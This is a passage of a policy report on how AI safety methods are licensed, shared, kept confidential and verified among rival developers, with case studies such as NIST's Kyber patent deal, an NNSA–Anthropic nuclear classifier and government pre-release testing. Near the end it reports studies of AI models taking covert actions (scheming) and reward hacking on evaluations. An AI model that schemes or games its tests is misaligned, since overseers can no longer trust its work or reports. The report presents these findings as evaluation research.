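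Copyleft licences, of which the GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best known, require anyone who distributes a modified program to offer its source code under the same terms. A developer that modifies a GPL evaluation tool and runs it only on its own machines does not have to release its code, because it has not distributed the tool. The Affero version also requires developers to offer the source code to people who use a modified program over a network. Google's published policy bans Affero code throughout the company. That policy would rule out a shared method released under the Affero licence, however good it was, even for internal use.

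Some licences restrict what people may do with a work. Meta's licence for its Llama models required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission, which applied to few companies except its largest rivals. Licences for academic datasets often allow only non-commercial use. This may prevent a company from using a test set on a model it plans to sell, since such testing is probably commercial use. A researcher who picks a non-commercial licence to keep companies from exploiting the work may thus exclude the developers whose models most need testing.

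A licence that bans harmful uses might also ban red-teaming if it is loosely worded. Such a licence needs an explicit exception for safety testing, or lawyers will spend time deciding whether a test is allowed.

### How NIST cleared the patents on Kyber

An open-source licence covers only the rights of the people who grant it. An outsider with a relevant patent can still sue. This was a problem for Kyber, an encryption method that NIST wanted used worldwide.

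A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements, stating a strong preference for methods that anyone could use without payment, because free availability had helped earlier standards spread. Kyber, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, became a leading candidate. Programmers could get its code under permissive terms, and Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project, still offers some versions under a choice of MIT or Apache 2.0. But two groups of patents might apply to the underlying mathematics, one belonging to French institutions and the other to a private American owner.

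Dustin Moody, who helped run the selection, recognised that even questions about patents could affect adoption. But Moody said NIST could not decide whether the patents applied, which was a legal question, and lacked "significant resources" to buy licences for everyone. In *Patent update* (October 2021), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein proposed that NIST postpone Kyber and similar designs until 2033, when both main patents would have expired, unless the owners gave up the patents. Bernstein had a competing design in the contest, although his proposal would have delayed some versions of that too.

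NIST negotiated licences to two patent portfolios before it published the Kyber standard. A *patent timeline* on Bernstein's website records that on 19 April 2022 NIST attributed the delay in announcing its choices to "legal and procedural steps", not technical problems. NIST chose Kyber on 5 July 2022, the same day it signed a licence with CNRS, the French national research centre, and the University of Limoges. In November it announced that it had signed with the holders of both portfolios and published excerpts of the licences. The final standard came out in August 2024 under a new name, ML-KEM. MLex's *NIST releases summary, excerpts of its license to two patent portfolios* (2024) reports that NIST released a fuller summary of the licences with it.

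The licences have four features that made them easy for competitors to use, according to NIST:

- They cover any company, public body or individual that implements the algorithm, including those that sell products containing it.
- Users pay no royalty, and their customers are protected too.
- Nobody has to sign, register or notify anyone.
- The licences are irrevocable and apply wherever the patents are valid.

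The protection covers Kyber "as published by NIST", and the American owner's licence excludes modified versions and extensions. The French owners' definition is broader, covering algorithms that NIST selected as well as standards based on them. Both the American and French owners can still enforce their patents against other uses.

The government apparently paid for the patents that users got free. The American owner's licence releases past claims only if NIST makes a payment, and it provides for late payment if Congress delays the money. EIP's *The contentious role of intellectual property in cryptographic standardisation* notes that the amount is not public.

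Competing companies adopted Kyber quickly. Signal added it to its messaging app in September 2023, Apple added it to iMessage in early 2024, and Google turned it on by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in March 2024 that post-quantum encryption protected nearly 2% of its connections that used the latest web encryption protocol. By October 2025, it reported that post-quantum encryption protected more than half of the human-generated traffic on its network. The two measures differ somewhat, but the growth between them is large.

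The licences only partly explain Kyber's adoption. Bernstein (2023) complained that the patent licence would not take effect until 2024, and the American owner's terms seem to support him, because they define the algorithm as a published NIST standard. Signal, Apple and Google all adopted Kyber before that standard existed. They may have thought a lawsuit unlikely once the owners had signed, or doubted that the patents applied. Kyber also spread because a few companies could switch it on for hundreds of millions of people through a software update, and because attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. The best evidence that patents mattered is NIST's explanation for the delay in 2022, though the two years between selection and standard were spent mostly on technical work.

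Some patent risk remained. In May 2022 another cryptographer, Yunlei Zhao, claimed that his patents, which the two licences do not cover, applied to Kyber, though he said he wanted credit and not money. ISARA, a security company with its own patents, promised in its *NIST Grant* not to enforce them against users of the standard, except those who sued ISARA or refused to make the same promise in return. A company with few patents gives up little by accepting, but one that earns money from its patents may prefer to pay ISARA a royalty.

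A government could copy the Kyber deal for an AI watermark or training technique by negotiating once on behalf of every developer, though the licence would need to be broader. A licence for one exact version suits encryption, which only works if both sides follow the same specification. But developers adapt safety methods to each new model, and terms like the American owner's would not cover the adapted versions.

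### Equal terms and slow uptake in DADSS

The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) is a shared safety technology that rival carmakers have developed with public money. The sensor is meant to detect when a driver has drunk too much and stop the car from moving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began the work in 2008 with the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety (ACTS), a nonprofit that represents carmakers, according to NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research*. ACTS had 15 member companies when the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) extended the partnership for five years, and 17 in a later count.

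ACTS owns all the rights, including those to methods for collecting data and installing sensors. In a progress report, NHTSA promised licences on equal terms to every applicant competent to make the equipment, and described plans to seek patents in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Africa. DADSS calls this "open licensing", which means that every buyer gets the same terms, not that the design is free or that anyone can download it.

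Equal terms remove rivals' frequent fear that a competitor will get the technology first or more cheaply. Even so, uptake has barely passed the trial stage. ACTS released its first design for licensing in December 2021. The design requires drivers to blow towards the sensor and is for commercial fleets that allow their drivers no alcohol. DADSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a trial with the American trucking company Schneider that was generating hundreds of thousands of miles of driving.

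The version for ordinary cars has to work without any action by the driver. ACTS expects to finish it by the end of 2026 and start licensing it in early 2027. DADSS confirms that no commercial licence is available yet, so no carmaker can be selling cars with this sensor, 18 years after the research began.

Licensing explains little of this delay, because for the first 13 years ACTS had no design to license. The engineering was hard, since a sensor in millions of cars must almost never stop a sober driver. Funding was also unreliable. Congress provided nothing for the first half of the 2013 financial year, and NHTSA committed the roughly $5.3 million for the second half only on the year's last day. In April 2025, further funding delays led ACTS to suspend work on a second sensor, which measures alcohol through the skin. Carmakers had little reason to hurry because no legal requirement was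 in force, and NHTSA had always intended the system to be voluntary, according to its *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety*.

The terms for prototypes may have slowed adoption slightly. ACTS supplies development kits, each with two sensors, only to companies with significant experience of mass-producing vehicles or vehicle parts, and only for internal, non-commercial tests. A small company, or a university that wants to check the sensor's accuracy, would probably not qualify. Carmakers do qualify, so these limits don't explain their absence.

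The effect of the licence should be easier to judge from 2027. If the sensor works and carmakers still don't install it, the reason could be the price, the terms, or that few drivers want to pay for a device that may stop their car from starting. The last of these corresponds to *d*, the business a company loses to a rival that doesn't adopt the technology, and equal licence terms don't reduce it.

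### Safety data made with a rival's model

AI research faces an obstacle that Kyber and DADSS did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all had terms of service that prohibit customers from using their models or the output to develop competing models. Companies adopted such terms mainly to stop rivals from training cheap imitations on an expensive model's answers, but the terms can also cover safety data.

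Suppose a university uses a public grant to generate 100,000 examples of dangerous requests with one of OpenAI's models, then labels them and publishes them under the MIT licence. Anthropic wants to use them to train a classifier that blocks such requests. The university can license its own rights, but that doesn't cancel its promise to OpenAI not to use the model's outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic didn't make that promise by downloading the data, though it may have done so through its own OpenAI account. Anthropic's lawyers would also have to decide whether a safety classifier counts as a competing model, or becomes part of one when built into Claude.

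Anthropic would probably win a dispute over this, and starting one would embarrass OpenAI. But lawyers often advise against a small legal risk when the benefit is also small, as it is here because engineers can generate their own examples in a few days. The shared dataset then goes unused even though nobody has refused permission. The problem is smaller for test sets, because a developer can use them to measure a model without training on them.

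Researchers can avoid the problem by generating data with an open-weight model under a permissive licence. Meta's early Llama licences barred people from using outputs to improve other language models. From July 2024 Meta allowed this use, on condition that the new model's name began with "Llama". OpenAI and Google are unlikely to accept that condition for a flagship product.

Funders are well placed to solve this in advance. Developers already support public programmes with money and model credits. A public funder could accept such support only on the written condition that any developer may train safety systems on data that grant holders produce with the credits. The companies would lose little, because the exception would not let rivals copy a model's general abilities.

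### Permission to test

Developers' terms also commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a researcher has to do to build a test of them. The developer may suspend the researcher's account and could in theory sue. Government institutes negotiate access for their own staff, but a university team with a government grant usually has the same contract as any other customer.

A developer wants evidence that a safety test works on leading models before spending money to adopt it. If researchers can test only open-weight models without legal risk, they may publish a method that developers have no reason to trust.

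*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, asks developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a company's monitoring system may not be able to tell a researcher from a criminal who sends the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers offer an independent appeal against suspensions and let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers.

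Developers can reduce the risk that an approved researcher might misuse or leak what a model produces by keeping their monitoring, limiting approval to named projects and requiring secure storage. US copyright law offers no general way around developers' terms of service. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for this kind of research, in part because the obstacles came mainly from those terms rather than from the law it was reviewing. Permission therefore has to come from developers, either voluntarily or because legislators require it.

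### When a free method fails

Suppose a developer replaces its own filter with a publicly funded classifier, and the classifier misses a request that leads to serious harm. The developer will struggle to recover money from the people who wrote the code. Software under the MIT and Apache licences comes "as is", without a warranty, and both licences exclude the authors' liability as far as the law allows.

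Under the Alignment Project contract, DSIT accepts no liability for losses from the funded work, and the recipient must cover any claims against the department that result from the recipient's own acts or failures. ARIA's terms are milder, capping each side's total liability at the size of the grant, with some exceptions. A small nonprofit whose classifier was about to go into a product with hundreds of millions of users might find DSIT's terms alarming and prefer to publish a paper and leave the software to someone else.

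The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects the software causes.

Using free software leaves a developer in no worse a legal position than using its own filter, since it bears the loss if either fails. But the developer doesn't get the protection a supplier could offer, such as a promise of repairs within a day and an agreement to share the cost of a failure. Without that protection, a developer would be more inclined to use a shared method as an additional check, where a failure does little damage, and to keep its own system for more important decisions. Companies have long sold support contracts for free software such as Linux. A funder could pay a firm to offer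 one for a shared safety method, which would also help with the maintenance problems that Inspect Evals has had.

### Choosing a licence

| Choice | What it encourages | What it deters |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | Quick trials and private changes with almost no legal work | Little, though users need not report their use and may worry about patents |
| Apache 2.0 | Use by companies that fear contributors' patents | Patent suits over the software, and contributions from firms that want to charge for their patents |
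| Copyleft (GPL or Affero) | Publication of improvements once someone distributes the software | Use in proprietary products and, with Affero, sometimes any use at all |
| Non-commercial or use-restricted licence | Academic research and control over misuse | Testing by the companies that sell the models |
| Exclusive patent licence | Investment by one company in a method that is expensive to finish | Use by its rivals |
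| Free patent licence for a published standard, as with Kyber | Identical use by competitors, without paperwork | Modified versions |
| Promise not to sue in return for the same promise, as with ISARA | Peace between companies that hold patents | Companies that earn money from their patents |
| Equal terms for qualified companies, as with DADSS | Confidence that no rival gets a better deal | Small companies and independent researchers |

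## Sharing results that cannot be published

Licences determine who may use a result once it is available, but some safety results never become generally available because publishing them would do harm. The content may be dangerous, or it may be classified and so restricted to people with government clearance. Publication may spoil a test by letting developers train models on the questions, or it may expose a weakness in one developer's product. In each case, rivals can still receive something useful, but less than they would from full publication.

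| Reason for secrecy | What can still reach rivals | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous or classified content | A finished safeguard, or a list of warning signs | The knowledge needed to check or extend it |
| Publication would spoil the test | A score, and perhaps some old questions | Use of the test in everyday development |
| A weakness in one developer's product | A warning about the type of weakness | Details that would help rivals find the same fault |

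### A nuclear classifier made without nuclear secrets

A company can't easily tell whether its model gives dangerous help with nuclear weapons, because the people best able to judge the answers work with classified information. In the United States, many of them work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the NNSA began trying to draw dangerous information out of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the work as possibly the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment.

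After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier together. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, based on its tests, and wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
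3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test conversations, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The NNSA thus kept its secrets, and Anthropic kept its users' conversations private. But Anthropic received the warning signs without all the knowledge behind them. If people start asking about weapons in a new way, its staff may have to ask the NNSA whether the change matters.

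In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The misses were therefore 5.2% of the harmful conversations and 3.8% of all conversations, which implies that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful. If there were 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of labeling all 80 correctly. In a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects, the same classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

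The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also detected Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published an error rate for real traffic.

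Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a fair objection to treating the classifier as proof of safety. But a model might still help by explaining and combining public information. Even if it couldn't, a classifier can alert a company to someone trying to build a weapon.

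Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson also told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The cost of adoption, *c*, depends on whether rivals receive the tool or only the blueprint. A rival might install a finished classifier fairly quickly, but a blueprint is useful only to a company that can get months of help from the NNSA.

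No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or has built its own version. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* links to news of the classifier but names no adopter. A rival could be using it privately, since the Forum releases material on this subject only after experts have reviewed it. Rivals are unlikely to be holding back for fear of losing business, because nuclear conversations are rare and the classifier monitors them without changing Claude's answers. They may have their own filters, or they may not want to depend on a competitor's design and an agency with limited staff.

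### A benchmark that developers cannot see

The NNSA declassified enough for Anthropic to build something, but another American programme gives developers much less. The White House's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic intelligence, decides which models cross the threshold to become "covered frontier models".

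The order also set up a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model in development is likely to be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Developers and the government choose those partners together. The order rules out a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director declined to name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

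OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its new model Astra for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody has to publish the results of a review, so outsiders can't tell whether this one changed the release.

Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn how its model did, but it can't run the benchmark during training to see whether the model is approaching the threshold.

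In October, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, criticised the order in a memo, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Federation objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Such mistakes could delay a harmless model for no security benefit or let a dangerous one through. Developers can't examine the tests or check that the NSA treats every company alike, and the Federation warns that they may therefore decide the programme isn't worth their time.

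The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests and report to the NSA, which would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and developers don't pay them. The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. A second group of experts could catch errors and compare how the NSA treats different companies. Developers still would not see the test questions, so they would have to trust the research centre as well as the NSA.

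*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods secret. Export controls have long worked this way. A company could look up an encryption key's length or a processor's speed and know whether the rules applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Published thresholds would help developers plan, although hacking skill is much harder to reduce to one number than key length. A public limit on computing power would be easy to apply, but it could miss a small model with unusual abilities.

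There is also a case for secrecy. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the programme's real use is to give the government a head start on cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If so, the programme could succeed without giving developers a method they can use. Developers' participation would also be poor evidence that they value the benchmark. De Mooy thinks they probably comply because resisting would be worse for them, and notes that an export-control order had recently shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days.

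### Keeping test questions secret

Many test questions contain nothing dangerous, but their authors keep them secret to prevent contamination. Contamination occurs when the questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve half the problems in a field and takes a test of 200 questions, 40 of which it has memorised. It gets those 40 right and half of the other 160, for a score of 60% instead of 50%.

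Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous skills, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because a model trained to refuse 200 published requests may still answer the next one. A developer has more to gain when its model looks too safe, so secrecy matters most for tests of safeguards.

The questions in a held-out test set stay secret so that nobody can train on them. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Every way of running a model on such questions requires either the model's developer or the holder of the questions to trust the other.

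| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tester sends the questions to the developer | Every question | The developer might train on them, even by accident |
| The tester sends questions to a model on the developer's servers | Every question, if the servers keep logs | Secrecy depends on a promise to keep no logs |
| The developer installs the model on the tester's machines | Only what the tester reports | The tester must protect a very valuable model from theft |

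The second arrangement is less safe than the third because the questions still pass through the developer's computers, even though the developer never receives a test file. Testers who need secrecy must either control the machines or have a contract that forbids logging. Neither is cheap, and a large model needs a lot of hardware.

A developer may have good reason to distrust a score from a secret test. Some answers in the key may be wrong, or the tester's choice of scorer, tools and number of attempts may have put the model at a disadvantage. If the test were public, the developer's engineers could read the transcripts and dispute particular questions, but they have no way to challenge a secret test's score, even though it may delay their product. Independent verification is needed to establish whether the score is sound, but a developer's doubts can prevent uptake even if the score is right.

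The tester can reduce these doubts without publishing the whole test. For example, it could hold 300 questions, publish the oldest 100 each year with the model's answers, and write 100 replacements. Developers could then check the quality of the old questions, and the other 200 would stay secret. The tester would have to keep paying experts to write new questions, so this approach suits a permanent public institute better than a university team with a three-year grant.

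Secrecy also affects how developers use a test. A developer can run a public test every night while it trains a model, but it can take a held-out test only when the tester is ready, perhaps once before release. The held-out test can still matter a great deal then, so a method could influence release decisions without ever entering routine use. The developer would then learn about a problem late, when it is most expensive to fix.

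### Weaknesses in one developer's model

Government institutes also find faults in particular products. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says that the institute would receive major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements to each company, working closely with the British institute.

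Both companies described the results in 2025. CAISI found two new weaknesses in an OpenAI agent and showed that they were serious, after the company's engineers had at first dismissed them as useless to an attacker. OpenAI also worked with AISI from May to August on safeguards against biological misuse, and gave it unreleased safeguards, internal monitoring tools and models without protections, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

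Anthropic gave both governments' testers versions of its models with different levels of protection. The testers also received documents on its safeguards and known weaknesses, and could see its classifiers' scores while testing, which Anthropic says sped up their discoveries. One weakness was so severe that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

This is some of the clearest evidence that publicly funded safety work has changed a leading developer's product. It comes from the companies themselves, which chose what to disclose and benefited from appearing open, but a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own safeguards. However, each company repaired its own system, and a rival would not receive that repair and might not know it needed one.

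CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the agreements cover targeted research and testing before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

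### How a warning reaches other developers

CAISI has agreements with five developers, so it can find weaknesses that no single developer can see. If it finds a fault in one company's model, it can check the other four for the same fault. It could then get all five fixed without telling anyone where the fault first appeared. Nothing public shows that CAISI regularly does this, and the 2024 announcement promised each company feedback only on its own models.

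A tester that finds a fault at one company and warns another has to decide how much detail to give. A warning such as "Check how your agent handles untrusted web pages" protects the first company but may be too vague to act on. A full account would let a rival reproduce the fault quickly, but it could also reveal how the first company's safeguards work. Removing the company's name helps only a little when there are just four it could be. If developers expect leaks, they may give testers less access next time, and the testers will find fewer faults.

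Developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities, such as ways of getting past a model's safeguards or tampering with its training data.
- Threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems.
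- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act on its own.

Sharing is voluntary. The Forum had already tried a simpler form of this, alerting researchers at other companies when Anthropic published weaknesses it had found or OpenAI published a report on misuse.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in these categories, including collections of attacks on safeguards and improved safety procedures. The Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* states that this helped companies make their models safer, but gives no example of a safeguard a company changed as a result.

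The full agreement isn't public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* found very few details about how the sharing works. Outsiders don't know how many warnings members have sent, how quickly they must send them or whether there are consequences for not sending them. The Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

Privacy may make the exchange possible. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers would approve sharing a worrying result with other developers more readily than publishing it, because the risk of bad publicity is smaller. But a member can read everyone else's warnings without contributing any. Because sharing is voluntary and outsiders cannot see who contributes, only the other members can press that member to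 contribute.

Membership limits who receives a warning. xAI has an agreement with CAISI but was not among the six members that the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), listed in testimony to Congress. Amazon and Meta were on his list but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. If CAISI finds a weakness in an xAI model, Meta therefore has no obvious way to learn of it unless CAISI or xAI contacts Meta directly. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers.

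Sharing lessons between developers and governments is also largely voluntary. In a paper on information sharing and incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early test results, often informally and on terms that both sides accept. It calls for clearer legal protections to encourage such briefings. These protections would reduce the risk of sharing, but a company would still have to decide that a warning was worth sending.

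The Forum could publish better evidence of uptake without revealing any weakness. It could report how many warnings members sent in a year, how many companies tested their own models after receiving one, how many found the same fault and how long they took to fix it.

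## How a safety result is verified before rivals rely on it

A developer that receives a warning from a rival, or a classifier from a government agency, has to decide whether to believe the accompanying claims. Suppose a university with a public grant reports that its method halves how often a model gives harmful answers. Before a developer builds the method into a product, it needs answers to four questions, and different people can supply them.

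| Question | Who can answer it | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Was the result real? | Any competent outside team | The prompts, code and transcripts, and the same version of the model |
| Does it hold on another developer's model? | That developer, or an institute that tests several companies' models | Permission to test the model, or the ability to retrain it if the method changes training |
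| Does it hold on the next model? | The developer, or a tester with early access | Each new model before its release |
| Did the adopter implement it as tested? | The developer's staff, or outsiders working inside the company | Internal settings, code and logs |

The access needed is harder to get further down the table. Outsiders can often check a published result without anyone's help, but only people inside a company can see how it has set up a method.

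### How many prompts are enough

Suppose the university's model gave harmful answers to 4% of prompts without the method and 2% with it. If the university used 500 prompts for each version, it counted 20 harmful answers in one group and 10 in the other. A difference of ten answers could be luck. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95 of every 100 such ranges would contain the true reduction:

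reduction ± 1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of prompts in each group. With 500 prompts per group, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 percentage points, so the method may have no effect. With 2,000 per group, it runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, which rules out zero. A university would need about 1,140 prompts per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out zero if the true reduction is two points.

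The formula assumes that every prompt is a separate piece of evidence and that the marking is always right. The interval changes a good deal when these assumptions fail:

| Design of the test | 95% interval for the reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 500 separate prompts in each group | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| 2,000 separate prompts in each group | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 2,000 prompts in each group, made from 200 topics with ten wordings each | −0.3 to 4.3 |
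| 2,000 separate prompts in each group, with an unreliable marker | −0.1 to 3.1 |
| The same 500 prompts for both versions, in the best case | 0.8 to 3.2 |

A tester learns less from ten wordings of one question than from ten different questions. If the correlation between answers on the same topic is 0.4, each prompt carries 1/(1 + 9 × 0.4) as much information as an independent one, so 2,000 prompts written in groups of ten are equivalent to about 435 independent prompts. An outsider who sees only the total cannot work out this smaller number.

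Marking errors make a safety method look less effective than it is. If a method halves the true rate of harmful answers from 4% to 2%, but the marker misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the measured rate falls from 8% to 6.5%, a drop of less than a fifth.

Giving both versions the same prompts makes the test more precise, because neither version can get harder questions by chance. In the best case, every prompt that produces a harmful answer with the method also produces one without it, and 500 prompts are then enough to rule out zero effect. A developer with limited money should therefore usually choose this design before paying for more prompts.

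Selective reporting is harder to detect. If a team tries 20 methods that do nothing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to reduce harm by a statistically significant amount. Retesting that method alone on new prompts would usually expose the mistake.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have run the same tests in three joint exercises held by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, and the third was a larger exercise on AI agents. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

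In the third exercise, Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the UK led tests of hacking skills. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the aim was to improve testing methods, so the scores mattered less than the problems participants ran into.

One problem was judging the agents' behaviour. Two models did this, and people checked their verdicts. The models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. Errors this large would hide the two-point improvement in the university's example. The network concluded that models can't yet reliably replace human judges for this work, which makes each repeat of the test more expensive.

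The pass rates were also hard to interpret, because an agent could fail a leakage task by sending a password to a stranger, but also by refusing a harmless request or failing to use its tools. The two models' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations. Some of that gap may reflect agents' lack of skill rather than unsafe behavior.

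The exercise also used far fewer distinct tasks than the total of about 1,500 that UK AISI gives. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets that add up to 158 tasks in English, which participants then translated into eight other languages. For one model in one language, a pass rate of 40% on 158 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 48%. That is probably too wide to confirm the network's tentative finding that safeguards work slightly better in English.

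For the hacking tests, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public benchmarks on two open models. They agreed on identical settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. Making the output more random lowered one model's accuracy and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use on a task produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

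A setting that suits one company's model may put another's at a disadvantage, even on the same test. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks before testing each new model in full. A developer whose model scores poorly could reasonably ask whether the tester did this.

The exercises were about measurement, and none tested a safeguard that worked on one company's model on another's. The network also withheld the models' names in the third exercise, so outsiders can't repeat those tests on the same models.

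### When rivals test each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic said that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped it improve its tools. It was also preparing to release some of its test materials to other developers.

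A rival makes a useful tester because it has its own methods and no reason to make the product look good. But its tests may suit its own models better, since engineers usually refine a test by running it on the models they already have. The scores also need interpretation. In one set of factual questions, OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Whether Claude did better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

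The exercise showed that a test can transfer from one developer to another, but this is harder to show for a safeguard. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research tested for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

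These reductions are large, but both models that showed them came from one developer. Google or Anthropic would have to retrain its own model to find out whether the method works there. Retraining costs far more than running a test and requires access that outside evaluators don't normally have. A public funder could pay for this trial on an open-weight model, but a rival developer would still have to repeat it on its own model.

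Independent testers can at least compare many models on equal terms. The startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking, or exploiting gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and decides their conclusions. It has also developed 12 tests with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it ranks.

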